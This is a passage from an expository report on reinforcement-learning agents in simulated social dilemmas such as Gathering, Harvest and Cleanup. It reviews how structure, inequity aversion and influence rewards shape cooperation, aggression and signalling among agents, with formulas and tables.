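| Larger neural network | More shooting | Less lone hunting |

The most revealing result is that larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In each game, the behaviour that became more common was the harder one. A peaceful player in Gathering can walk to the apples and mostly ignore its rival, while an aggressive one has to aim a beam at a moving target. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordinating with a partner.

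The difficulty of learning a behaviour is therefore a third cause of restraint, alongside motive and structure. An agent may leave its rival alone because it has nothing to gain from an attack, or because it never learned to attack well. In the second case, a more capable successor trained in the same environment might attack. A payoff table can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it lists the payoff of each policy but not how likely an agent is to learn it.

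Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, offer stronger evidence because they kept the reward rules fixed and changed only how predictable the world was. Two agents moved on a 5-by-5 grid with a stag and two plants. Catching the stag together gave each agent a reward of 25, reaching a plant gave a reward of 2, and meeting the stag alone gave a penalty of 1. The eight versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag walked toward the nearest agent or wandered at random. The agents learned by PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from recent experience.

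In five versions the agents learned to hunt together most of the time. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they settled on plants, and their combined reward rarely rose above 4 when 50 was possible. Training twelve times as long and searching for better settings made no difference.

Caution is a poor explanation for this. With these payoffs, an agent choosing once should hunt if it thinks its partner is more than about 12 per cent likely to hunt. Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one players would choose to limit their risk, but by the usual test, which compares R + S with T + P, hunting is risk-dominant by 24 to 4. The problem seems to be that agents that still move clumsily seldom corner a wandering stag together, so they get few chances to learn how large the reward for a joint hunt is.

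The researchers then took the three failing versions, removed the reward for plants and added a small penalty for every step. After 500 rounds, they restored the original rules for another 500. The agents kept earning far more than foragers could. Selfish agents in the same final environment thus reached different outcomes depending on how they had trained, a difference that neither their motives nor that environment's structure can explain.

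### When patience helps

The discount result at first seems to conflict with the familiar argument that players who care about the future will cooperate because they don't want to spoil a valuable relationship. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when this argument holds for self-interested reinforcement learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*.

The basic game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. If current choices have no later consequences, no discount factor γ makes cooperation the better choice. Learners that explore very little can still appear to cooperate, because they seldom try defecting and so misjudge its value. The analysis then adds various delayed consequences for defecting. In each case, cooperation is stable, meaning that learners near it return to it, if γ is large enough for the later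 loss to outweigh the immediate gain.

| Situation | Later cost of defecting | Condition for stable cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The same two players meet repeatedly | A round of mutual defection | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Players see a stranger's reputation with probability q | Later partners refuse to help | γq > c/b |
| Defection degrades a shared environment, lowering the benefit from b₁ to b₂ | A poorer next round | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) |
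| k players share a public fund, whose multiplier falls from r₁ to r₂ if the environment degrades | A higher risk of a poorer next round | k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂), where γ(r₁ − r₂) ≥ 1 |

The first condition concerns win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they differed. A player who defects against it saves c in that round. Both players then defect in the next round, so each loses the b − c they would have received from mutual cooperation, and after that they cooperate again. Defecting leaves the player worse off if γ(b − c) > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, this holds for any γ above 0.25.

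A harsher strategy that never forgives a defection needs only γ > c/b to be stable, but it becomes unstable when agents are very patient and explore little. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is never stable, because the best reply to it is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

This is consistent with the finding of Leibo and colleagues. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, which in Gathering are the gains from aggression. In the poorest case of the rough calculation above, suppose a hit removes the rival for 50 steps. With γ at 0.99, an agent forgoes about 0.96 apples in present value during the ten steps of aiming and gains an extra 3.6 from its time alone, so it shoots. With γ at 0.9, it would forgo 0.65 apples and gain only 0.35, so it keeps picking apples.

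Gathering also lacks most of the harmful later consequences that Geng and colleagues rely on. Apples return on a timer regardless of how the players behave, so shooting does not degrade the environment, and players have no reputations. A removed player may shoot when it returns, but it would often have shot anyway. The networks choose actions from the current view, which makes it hard for them to learn to reward a rival for not shooting earlier.

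The two studies also measure different things, since a stable pattern need not be one that training reaches. Always defecting is stable in the repeated games too, but in simulations with γ at 0.999, agents that began as defectors switched to cooperation, helped by random variation in their experience. Geng and colleagues found that the switch was quicker with smaller batches, where the agent averages fewer interactions in each update and learning is noisier. This need not conflict with Leibo and colleagues' finding that a larger store of experience reduced defection, because they varied how much old experience the agent keeps to learn from. They suggest that the extra experience helps players in Gathering learn to dodge.

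Patience is also not always enough. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) models a group that risks the collapse of a shared system. If the collapse would be severe enough and is far enough off, concern for the future can turn the tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem, or even make cooperation the better choice whatever others do. Under other conditions, the tragedy remains even when concern for the future is strong.

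The number of agents interacting also matters. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and very patient agents, the last condition in the table permits stable cooperation in groups of up to four. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. An agent with more neighbours has shorter runs of play against opponents with the same strategy. This has much the same effect as a lower discount factor and makes defection more likely.

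### The shared orchard

Perolat and colleagues studied selfish deep Q-learners in a commons that the players can exhaust, unlike the apple patch in Gathering. They first trained one agent alone and found that it learned to harvest sustainably. Restraint was in its own interest because it would eat whatever it saved.

Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate the apples they came across and learned not to use the time-out beam, and apples stayed plentiful. In the second, the agents became good at harvesting, and the orchard collapsed. At the worst point they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the last apple was gone about halfway through the episode.

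From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its original level, without the agents learning moderation. They had learned that removing a competitor with the beam benefited them when apples were scarce, and they came to do so even when apples were less scarce. Because many agents were sitting out 25 steps at a time, fewer were eating, and the orchard survived. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably. A good collective return therefore does not prove restraint, since here it depended on agents attacking each other.

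The experimenters also compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam however many others abstained, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to use it. The group as a whole did best when seven agents abstained and the rest fired. It was wasteful for every agent to fire, but some firing helped the group because nothing else limited the harvest.

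Another experiment changed the distribution of power, which is the second half of what structural realists mean by structure. Only one agent out of twelve could fire. It took over a small territory, drove the others out, kept the apples inside it growing and earned more than they did. The eleven unarmed agents stripped the rest of the map. All twelve had the same selfish reward, but only the armed agent could expect to eat the apples it left to grow.

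Walls had a similar effect when every agent was armed. Perolat and colleagues compared maps whose regions had a single entrance, several entrances or no walls. The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the rewards became, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples behind it. This lead eventually faded on a map with regions of equal quality, but it lasted where one region was more fertile than the others. Exclusion protected the orchard but made rewards less equal, partly because of luck in which agent learned first.

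The recovery also depends on how the agents learn. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced it with deep Q-learners in the same kind of commons. When they trained agents with PPO on the same selfish reward, the orchard collapsed and did not recover under any settings or training length they tried. They suggest that greedy play reinforces itself under PPO because PPO learns only from recent episodes, and once the agents are greedy, those episodes all end in collapse. Q-learners also keep older experience. If this is right, the environment and the motive together do not determine the outcome, and a claim about what selfish agents do in a commons should name the learning algorithm.

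### Newer worlds

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used no reward. Their agents have small neural networks, reproduce when they have gathered enough resources, and pass on slightly mutated copies of their networks. Populations can exceed 60,000. An agent that dies drops whatever it was carrying, so a killer can eat its victim's supplies. Predation evolved, and did so more reliably in larger worlds. Agents with vision evolved better foraging and attacking than agents without it. As in Gathering, an attack could benefit the attacker by giving it more to eat, but here behaviour changed only through mutation and selection, with no learning during an agent's life.

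Scarcity can also change the effect of other causes. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied AI agents that each decide whether to try to use a resource of limited capacity, without knowing its capacity or the number of other agents. When the resource was scarce, individual learning and a greater variety of underlying models both made dangerous overloads more common, but overloads became less common when agents formed groups.

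Observers can easily mistake an effect of the environment's structure for a social motive. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026), agents search for targets they cannot see, but they can see whether a nearby agent has just found one. Each agent earns reward only for its own finds. Once the agents could see far enough, they began to gather in clusters, which looked sociable but was a by-product of searching for targets. Clustering began only at a much longer range of vision when a find emptied the target for every agent instead of just the finder.

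### The motives nobody varied

Selfish learners in these worlds attacked one another without hatred, envy or any built-in wish for power. Structure can therefore be enough to turn indifferent agents into aggressors, and abundance can be enough to keep them peaceful. Neither result shows that anarchy causes conflict, because no version of Gathering had an authority to restrain the players, yet only some versions were violent. The versions differed in how much players gained by attacking, which is closer to Glaser's or Jervis's account than to Mearsheimer's.

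The evidence could also support Schweller. An agent that earns reward for every apple never has enough, so it resembles a greedy state more than one that seeks only security. A test of whether anarchy sets contented actors against each other would need agents that gain nothing from apples beyond a modest number. The question would be whether they still shot their rivals for fear of losing their share.

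Regard for others might also have changed the outcome in the same world. In the rough calculation, with 0.2 apples appearing per step and the rival removed for 50 steps, the shooter gains 4 apples and the rival loses 4. An agent would stop shooting only if it gave the rival's reward at least as much weight as its own. With 0.4 apples per step, the shooter gains half an apple and the rival loses 9.5, so a weight of 6 per cent on the rival's reward would be enough. If the real game works at all like this, mild concern for others would prevent much of the violence in moderately poor worlds but hardly any in the poorest. Leibo and colleagues could not have detected this, because none of the agents they trained gave any weight to its rival's reward.

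## Agents that dislike unequal rewards

A year after Leibo and colleagues varied the environment but not the agents' motives, some of the same researchers varied the motives in two fixed environments, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the inequity-aversion paper introduced at the start, explains how they built a dislike of unequal rewards into agents that learn over time. Other researchers were still testing and repairing these agents in 2026.

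### A running score

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares the players' final payoffs, which suits one-off games. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies the same two penalties to a two-player matrix game like the earlier example. In a simulated world, agents receive rewards at different times. If one agent eats an apple at step 40 and its neighbour eats one at step 41, comparing their rewards at each step puts the first agent ahead and then the neighbour, although they are doing equally well.

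Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a trace, which is a running score of its extrinsic reward that fades with time. The trace of agent j at step t is

eⱼ(t) = d × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is the reward at that step and d, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write the reward that training then maximises as

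uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents, each sum runs over all the others, and α and β are the weights on envy and guilt, as before. An envious agent here is simply a program with a positive α. At every step, each agent can also see everybody's trace.

Suppose there are five agents, with α = 5 and β = 0.05. One of them has just eaten an apple, which brings its trace to 2, while the others' traces are 4, 4, 2 and 0. It is behind two agents by 2 each, which lowers its reward by 5/4 × 4 = 5. It is ahead of one agent by 2, which lowers its reward by another 0.05/4 × 2 = 0.025. Its reward for the step is 1 − 5 − 0.025, or about −4.03. Without the apple, its trace would have been 1 and its reward about −8.76. Eating therefore raised its reward by about 4.74, nearly five times what a selfish agent would gain, because the apple also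 reduced its envy.

Even a guilt weight of 0.05 can offset the reward from an apple worth 1, because the trace penalizes the agent for the same apple over many steps. If d is 0.95, one apple adds 1 to the trace now, 0.95 at the next step, 0.90 at the one after, and 20 in total. An agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 of reward for each of those units, so the guilt from one apple adds up to 1 before discounting, as much as the apple was worth. A weight that would hardly change a choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore change behaviour in a game that lasts 1,000 steps.

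### Guilt in Cleanup

Selfish groups did badly in Cleanup, and envy did not help. In groups of five guilt-prone agents, two steadily cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high.

Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt gives agents a clear signal in this game. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by letting the others catch up, and the fastest way to do that is to clean the river, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat. Guilty agents soon learn this by trial and error. Envious agents can fine free-riders, which may push the free-riders to try something new, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

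The formula suggests that envy may even discourage cleaning. Suppose a cleaner's work lets each of the other four agents eat one more apple. An envious cleaner that started level with them is now one apple behind all four, which lowers its reward by 5 at that step and by nearly as much at the next. A guilty cleaner that started one apple ahead of them all is now level with them.

Guilt worked only when a large share of the group had it, presumably because agents without guilt can eat whatever the others grow.

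### Envy in Harvest

In Harvest the results were almost the opposite. A group of five guilt-prone agents did slightly better than a selfish group. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing.

The envious agent did this by fining the agents that took too much. Take an agent with α = 5 and no guilt, whose trace is 2. A greedy harvester has a trace of 10 and the other three agents have 2 each. Ignoring the fading of the traces over a single step, the envious agent's options are:

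| Action | Extrinsic reward | Envy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Eat an apple | 1 | 8.75 | −7.75 |
| Fine the harvester | −1 | 3.75 | −4.75 |

A selfish agent would eat the apple and never give up reward to fine anyone. The envious agent does best by fining the harvester, because the fine of 50 leaves the harvester with far less reward than it has. The fine is 50 times the value of an apple, so a scarce apple isn't worth taking if the chance of being fined for it is more than 2 per cent.

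Hughes and colleagues also point out that agents discover greedy strategies by experimenting and carry them out clumsily at first. A fine therefore only has to outweigh the small gain an agent makes at that stage.

Guilt is less effective in Harvest, they argue, because whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples are nearby, and that changes quickly. Guilt is therefore a noisy signal of whether the agent is overusing the orchard. A fine, by contrast, penalizes the overuser when and where the overuse happens.

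The envy penalty gives an agent a reason to hurt whoever is ahead, and in Harvest the agent ahead is often the one stripping a patch. Nothing in the penalty refers to the orchard or to anybody's welfare, so the Harvest result is not a case of kind agents making peace. The policing also reduces the group's total reward. Each hit lowers it by as much as leaving 51 apples uneaten, and Hughes and colleagues call the method grossly inefficient.

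A smaller experiment shows that agents can dislike unequal rewards without having much goodwill. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten. The poorer agent gained nothing by pressing it. Selfish agents did not press the button, but envious agents did. Guilt-prone agents were more generous in two companion games, where they used a button to send apples to the other room even when the apples came from their own supply.

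The result with one envious agent also makes motive and structure harder to separate, because that agent's motive became part of the other agents' environment. The other four agents were still selfish. They held back because they would otherwise be fined, and it made no difference to them whether the fines came from an envious agent or a rule of the game.

### The importance of timing

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the penalty mattered. When they delayed the intrinsic reward, for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest, the benefit disappeared in both games.

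In both games, greedy behavior brings an immediate reward but does its harm slowly. An agent learning from noisy experience has trouble connecting the two, which researchers call the problem of temporal credit assignment. Inequity aversion avoids this problem because an agent that grabs the apples is penalized as soon as it gets ahead of the others. Hughes and colleagues describe this as an "early warning system".

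If the penalties had changed only what the agents were trying to achieve, a perfect and patient learner would have responded to a late penalty much as it did to an immediate one. The delay test is therefore good evidence that the motive worked partly by helping the agents learn. The test is not completely clean, since a late penalty is also discounted more heavily and may arrive while the agent is doing something harmless. As the previous section showed, agents may fail to cooperate because cooperation is hard to learn, and here an intrinsic reward seems to have made it easier to learn as well as more worthwhile.

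This makes it harder to attribute the results to motive alone. Another immediate signal linking overuse to its consequences might have had the same effect on agents with no concern for fairness.

### Objections

A referee for the 2018 NeurIPS conference recommended accepting the paper by Hughes and colleagues but questioned the purpose of the agents. The referee asked why a designer who controls every agent wouldn't train them all on the group's total reward. Guilt also seemed to the referee a bad idea when the designer controls only some of the agents, because it makes those agents "very exploitable". The referee wanted to see what each type of agent earned in mixed groups, since evolution would favour the type that earned more.

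The practical answer to the first question is that a shared reward tells each agent little about its own contribution. The point about exploitation is harder to answer. A guilt-prone agent gives something up whenever it is ahead, and a selfish neighbour can take it without giving anything back. An envious agent is harder to exploit because it retaliates, though this leaves everyone worse off.

A second referee thought the results looked "cherry-picked" and doubted they would hold beyond the chosen games. The referee became more favourable after reading the researchers' reply, but later tests have given the doubt some support.

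Another difficulty is that the agents have to know one another's rewards. A simulation can provide this information. Outside a simulation, an agent can usually see what another agent does but not how much reward it receives.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to the other agents' observations and actions, which it receives during training. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple brings 1 point will predict 1 point for a neighbour that eats one.

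In Clean Up (the paper's version of Cleanup) with five agents, selfish learners averaged a collective return of 248. Agents with the original form of inequity aversion, which saw the true rewards, averaged 964. Agents that estimated both the rewards and what the others were about to earn averaged 1,353. The poorest agent earned about 252 in the groups that estimated rewards, compared with 96 in the groups that saw the true rewards.

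Most of the improvement seems to have come from the look-ahead, which doubled the collective return of the agents that worked from estimates. Hiding the rewards did not improve the results. When the researchers limited every agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares, however, agents that used the look-ahead with inequity aversion earned nothing in Clean Up, whether they saw the true rewards or estimated them. The reward estimates were still accurate, but the agents misjudged the prospects of others from views of unfamiliar parts of the map.

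### A gap is not always a fault

The look-ahead helped because a trace counts only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks far behind one that has just eaten, even if apples are about to grow for both. Mohamed and colleagues found that when agents had a strong penalty for being ahead and saw the true traces, they stopped eating altogether, which removed the inequality but left every agent with nothing. The tuning procedure therefore selected a weak penalty for these agents.

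More generally, inequity aversion penalises differences in reward, so it is useful only when those differences show who is cooperating.

Agents that dislike unequal rewards stop showing restraint when they differ from one another. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners were behind whatever they did and stopped moving, while the high earners collected the remaining apples. A related motive, which penalises any departure from equal shares, had a more aggressive result. Low and high earners fired their beams equally often, but the low earners aimed at the high earners. In this version, a hit removes the target for 25 steps, which narrows the reward gap. A motive meant to produce fairness therefore gave agents a reason to attack neighbours that may have done nothing wrong.

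Demir and colleagues' remedy is to judge each agent against its own range. They rescale the trace to

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far),

so a low earner with a trace of 3 on a range from 0 to 4 counts as level with a high earner at 9 on a range from 0 to 12, since both score 0.75. They also let designers give a heavier fairness penalty to agents whose actions affect others more, and they replaced the view of everyone's rewards with estimates that agents pass on when they meet. With these changes, both types harvested more sustainably and fired less. The method needs somebody to decide which differences are excusable, however. A range based on past earnings treats an agent that earns little because it is unlucky in the same way as one that earns little because the rules pay it less.

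A group can also deplete a resource while its members' rewards stay nearly equal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that pairs of selfish agents in Harvest scored 0.99 on a measure of equality whose maximum is 1, even though they had eaten nearly all the apples by the end. When all the agents overuse the orchard at the same rate, guilt and envy give them little reason to hold back.

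The researchers behind that paper combined fairness with regard for the other agent's reward. For two agents with positive returns, the value is

u = [s × (own return)^ρ + (1 − s) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where s is again the share of weight on the agent's own return. When ρ is 1, this is the regard for others described earlier, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. With s = 0.5 and ρ = 1, returns of 8 and 2 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. With ρ = 0.5 the unequal pair is worth only 4.5. The formula uses future returns instead of a trace of past rewards, so a cleaner gets credit for the apples that its work will bring.

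The researchers tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. With s at 0.3, both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten with ordinary inequity aversion. In all ten runs with selfish agents, one agent cleaned and the other ate. Agents with the combined motive also earned more than twice as much per step as those with inequity aversion (0.31 against 0.14).

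In Harvest, agents with the combined motive earned 0.72 per step, selfish agents 0.49, and inequity-averse agents 0.43. These figures come from a single random seed and groups of two, so the small gap between inequity-averse and selfish agents may mean little. Varying the two parts of the combined motive separately was more informative. Putting more weight on the other agent's reward reduced overuse and eventually ended it, while a stronger preference for equality made little difference until it became extreme.

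These agents seldom punished anyone. The researchers count this as a limitation, since punishment helps sustain cooperation among people. But it also makes their restraint in Harvest much closer to what most people would call considerate behaviour than anything the envious agents did.

### How much guilt

Hughes and colleagues found their penalty weights by testing many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data instead. In the data they used, 40 participants chose between a safe payment and an even-odds lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner, and reported how happy they felt. Mehta and Shah measured how much more a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. The difference gave a guilt weight of 1.118.

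They then trained two agents on a similar lottery. The agents took turns choosing for both, and the chooser was penalized when a risky choice left its partner with less than the lottery's average payment. This guilt differs from the kind Hughes and colleagues describe because it depends on having caused a bad result, and the chooser can incur it even when its partner is still ahead of it.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return |
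|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 46% | 18.4 |

People made the safe choice for themselves and a partner 48 per cent of the time, so the weight from human data came closest to matching their behaviour. Mehta and Shah conclude that measured human responses can replace some of the usual trial and error.

The evidence for this weight is thin. Its standard error is 7.39, so the estimate is compatible with no guilt at all or with several times as much. The researchers acknowledge that it is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each condition from only one random seed, which is too few to distinguish a weight of 1.118 from 1. Agents could also match the overall human rate of safe choices while choosing safety in quite different lotteries than people did.

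The study shows that the right guilt weight depends on the designer's goal. A designer who wanted the highest total return would have picked the selfish agents, but one who wanted agents that choose as people do would have picked the most guilt-prone ones.

The best weight also depends on the setting. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues tuned the original inequity-averse agents separately for each group size. The agents earned 820 in groups of three and 964 in groups of five, but only 345 in groups of seven, where selfish agents earned 313. The researchers suggest that each agent in a larger group has more neighbours who might earn more than it does, though they did not isolate the cause.

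### One motive in different games

Mohamed and colleagues also ran the original inequity-averse agents in three games with the same learning algorithm. The first, Escape Room, has five agents, and at least three must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent waiting at the door when it opens earns 10. The table shows the average collective return over eight runs.

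| Game | What cooperation requires | Selfish agents | Inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | Paying a small cost so that others can leave | −0.3 | 17.0 (the maximum) |
| Clean Up | Cleaning the river | 248 | 964 |
| Commons Harvest | Leaving apples to regrow | 211 | −1,935 |

The researchers chose the penalty weights separately for each game, so weights carried over from another game can't explain the last row. The result varied greatly between runs, but the collective return can be this low only if agents use the beam heavily. The loss equals about 38 hits per episode.

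Hughes and colleagues had found envy most useful in this type of game, with the same fines. Mohamed and colleagues used seven agents instead of five, a different map and a different learning algorithm, and any of these could have contributed. Another possible reason is who receives the fines. A selfish agent that loses 50 points has no reason to shoot back, because shooting loses it a point and earns nothing, but an envious agent falls far behind the others and can catch up quickly by hitting them. One envious agent among selfish ones can therefore police the group, while a group of envious agents may keep retaliating against each other. Hughes and colleagues' results show that such retaliation is not inevitable, but their agents' heavy losses to fines suggest that it was a risk in their experiments too.

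In Commons Harvest, agents that disliked being behind behaved much as Waltz would expect of states concerned with relative gains. In the original Harvest, the same dislike protected the orchard. A structural realist could see some support in this, since the situation determined the motive's effect. But in the study by Hughes and colleagues, selfish agents faced the same situations and failed in both games, so the situation alone did not determine the outcome.

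These experiments also cannot identify which feature of a game makes guilt or envy useful, because Cleanup and Harvest differ in which agents give up reward to cooperate, how apples grow and how quickly selfish behaviour does harm. Identifying it would require changing one feature at a time while keeping the motive fixed. A good first test would be to remove the fining beam from Harvest, since an envious agent could then respond to a greedy neighbour only by eating faster.

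## Agents rewarded for influencing others

Inequity-averse agents need to know what their neighbours earn. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tests a motive that requires knowing only what the neighbours do. Its agents earned an intrinsic reward for changing other agents' actions, and groups containing them collected far more apples in Cleanup and Harvest than selfish groups did.

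### How the reward works

Suppose agent k has just acted and agent j is about to respond. The influence reward for k comes from four steps:

1. Find the probability of each of j's possible next actions, given what k really did.
2. Replace k's action with others it could have taken, and find j's probabilities after each of them.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each of k's possible actions by how likely k was to choose it.
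4. Measure how far j's probabilities in step 1 lie from that average. This distance is k's reward.

As a formula, the reward is

cₖ = Σ D[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the other agents, aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions, sⱼ is the situation as j observes it, and p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average from step 3. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities: D[p ‖ q] = Σ p ln(p/q). Training then maximises a weighted sum of the extrinsic reward and cₖ.

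Suppose k sends one of two signals, each equally likely, and j goes left with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. On average, j goes left half the time. If k sends the first signal, its reward is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If j ignored the signals, k would earn nothing. If j always obeyed them, k would earn ln 2, or about 0.69.

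The reward also depends on how predictable k is. If k sends the first signal nine times in ten, it earns about 0.03 for that signal and 1.24 for the other, for an average of 0.15. An agent that always does the same thing earns nothing, however closely the others watch it. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

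The calculation doesn't include apples or j's welfare, so the first signal earns 0.37 whether the left path leads j to an apple or a dead end.

### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues used groups of five agents and ran each method's best settings with five random seeds. The selfish baseline was A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward. They acted first, and the experimenters read the other agents' probabilities directly from their networks. One comparison group could see every agent's actions but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, but the influence reward eventually helped significantly more. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. The best Cleanup setting also rewarded the other agents for being influenced, which gave them an extra reason to pay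 attention.

One influencer in Cleanup learned to signal by moving. It crossed the map only when going after an apple and otherwise stayed still, so a neighbour that could not see the apple could infer from the movement that there was one. When the influencer did not head for the field, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

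The second experiment added a message channel. At every step, each agent sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. The agents learned one policy for acting, trained only on extrinsic reward, and another for sending messages, trained partly on influence. Groups with the influence reward learned faster than groups with only the channel, and earned more for most of training. Their symbols also matched the sender's actions more consistently. Influence was rare, rising above its average in fewer than one step in ten.

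In the third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions from what it could see. It used these predictions to calculate its own influence, so it didn't need to read the other agents' networks. It counted influence only over agents in view, whose actions it predicted more accurately. Agents that learned to make the same predictions but earned no reward for influence did better than the selfish baseline and worse than the influencers.

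| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse (earlier best) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through predictions | 392 | 588 |

Jaques and colleagues write that agents rewarded for influence beat the earlier best final collective returns of 275 and 750. The best version in each game did, but no single version beat both scores. The version with predictions, the only one that could train without access to other agents' networks, beat the earlier score in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

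The researchers also excluded from the Harvest scores any run in which an agent failed to learn to pick apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. These runs had very high collective returns because four agents deplete the orchard more slowly than five.

### Influence without goodwill

Jaques and colleagues built a small test world in which one agent is trapped in a box. The other can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. After training, selfish agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

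The agent opened the box because doing so had a large effect on what its neighbour did next, not out of kindness. The same formula could have rewarded it for locking a free neighbour in, had it been able to do that too. Jaques and colleagues call their reward a social form of empowerment, a term for an agent's power to affect its future surroundings. They concede that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way".

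The three classic games from the start of this report show when that is likely. Suppose one player moves first, as the influencers did in the first experiment, and the second player sees that move and picks the reply with the highest payoff for itself. While the first player still tries both moves equally often, its influence reward is either zero or 0.69.

| Game | Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Influence reward | First player's best move, apart from influence |
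|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Defect | 0 | Defect |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect | 0.69 | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate | 0.69 | Defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player defects whatever the first does, so the first cannot influence it and the reward changes nothing. In the Stag Hunt, a first player that influences the second also cooperates. In Chicken, it exploits the second player, because it does best by defecting and leaving the second to give way.

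The influence reward can do some harm even in the Stag Hunt. A first player that always cooperates has no influence, because its move never varies. A first player that values a nat of influence as much as a point of payoff therefore does best by defecting about once in 20 moves.

Cleanup is closer to Chicken than to the other two games, and the influencer that signalled by moving fits that pattern. If it stood still whenever it was not chasing apples, it probably did little of the cleaning, so it may have been a free-rider even though it provided useful information.

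### Messages, threats and lies

Jaques and colleagues argue that a message channel avoids uncooperative influence. A listener can ignore messages, and its actions are trained only on its own extrinsic reward, so it will act on a message only if doing so increases that reward.

Across 100 sampled combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation between how much agents were influenced and how much they earned was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but agents that learn well in general might both use messages better and pick more apples. In Harvest, a message that helps a listener find apples might also help it strip the orchard.

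A listener can also have good reason to heed a message that does it no good. Suppose a speaker sends a certain symbol and then fines any neighbour 50 points for staying near its apples. The neighbour will learn to leave when it receives the symbol, to avoid the fine. The speaker gains both influence and apples, while the neighbour is worse off than if the speaker had never made the threat.

Lying can also persist if it is not too frequent. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and only the speaker can see it. A listener that guesses finds it half the time. If the speaker tells the truth six times in ten, the listener still does better by following its messages than by guessing. The speaker can lie the other four times and keep all its influence.

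Jaques and colleagues reply that lying has no advantage when agents meet repeatedly, because a liar loses its influence over time, though they accept that this may not hold in one-off encounters. Their Cleanup experiment is a weak test of this argument because, in its best setting, the message policy earned no reward from apples, so a speaker had nothing to gain by misdirecting a neighbour. In Harvest, the message policy did earn reward from apples, but the researchers did not report how often messages were false.

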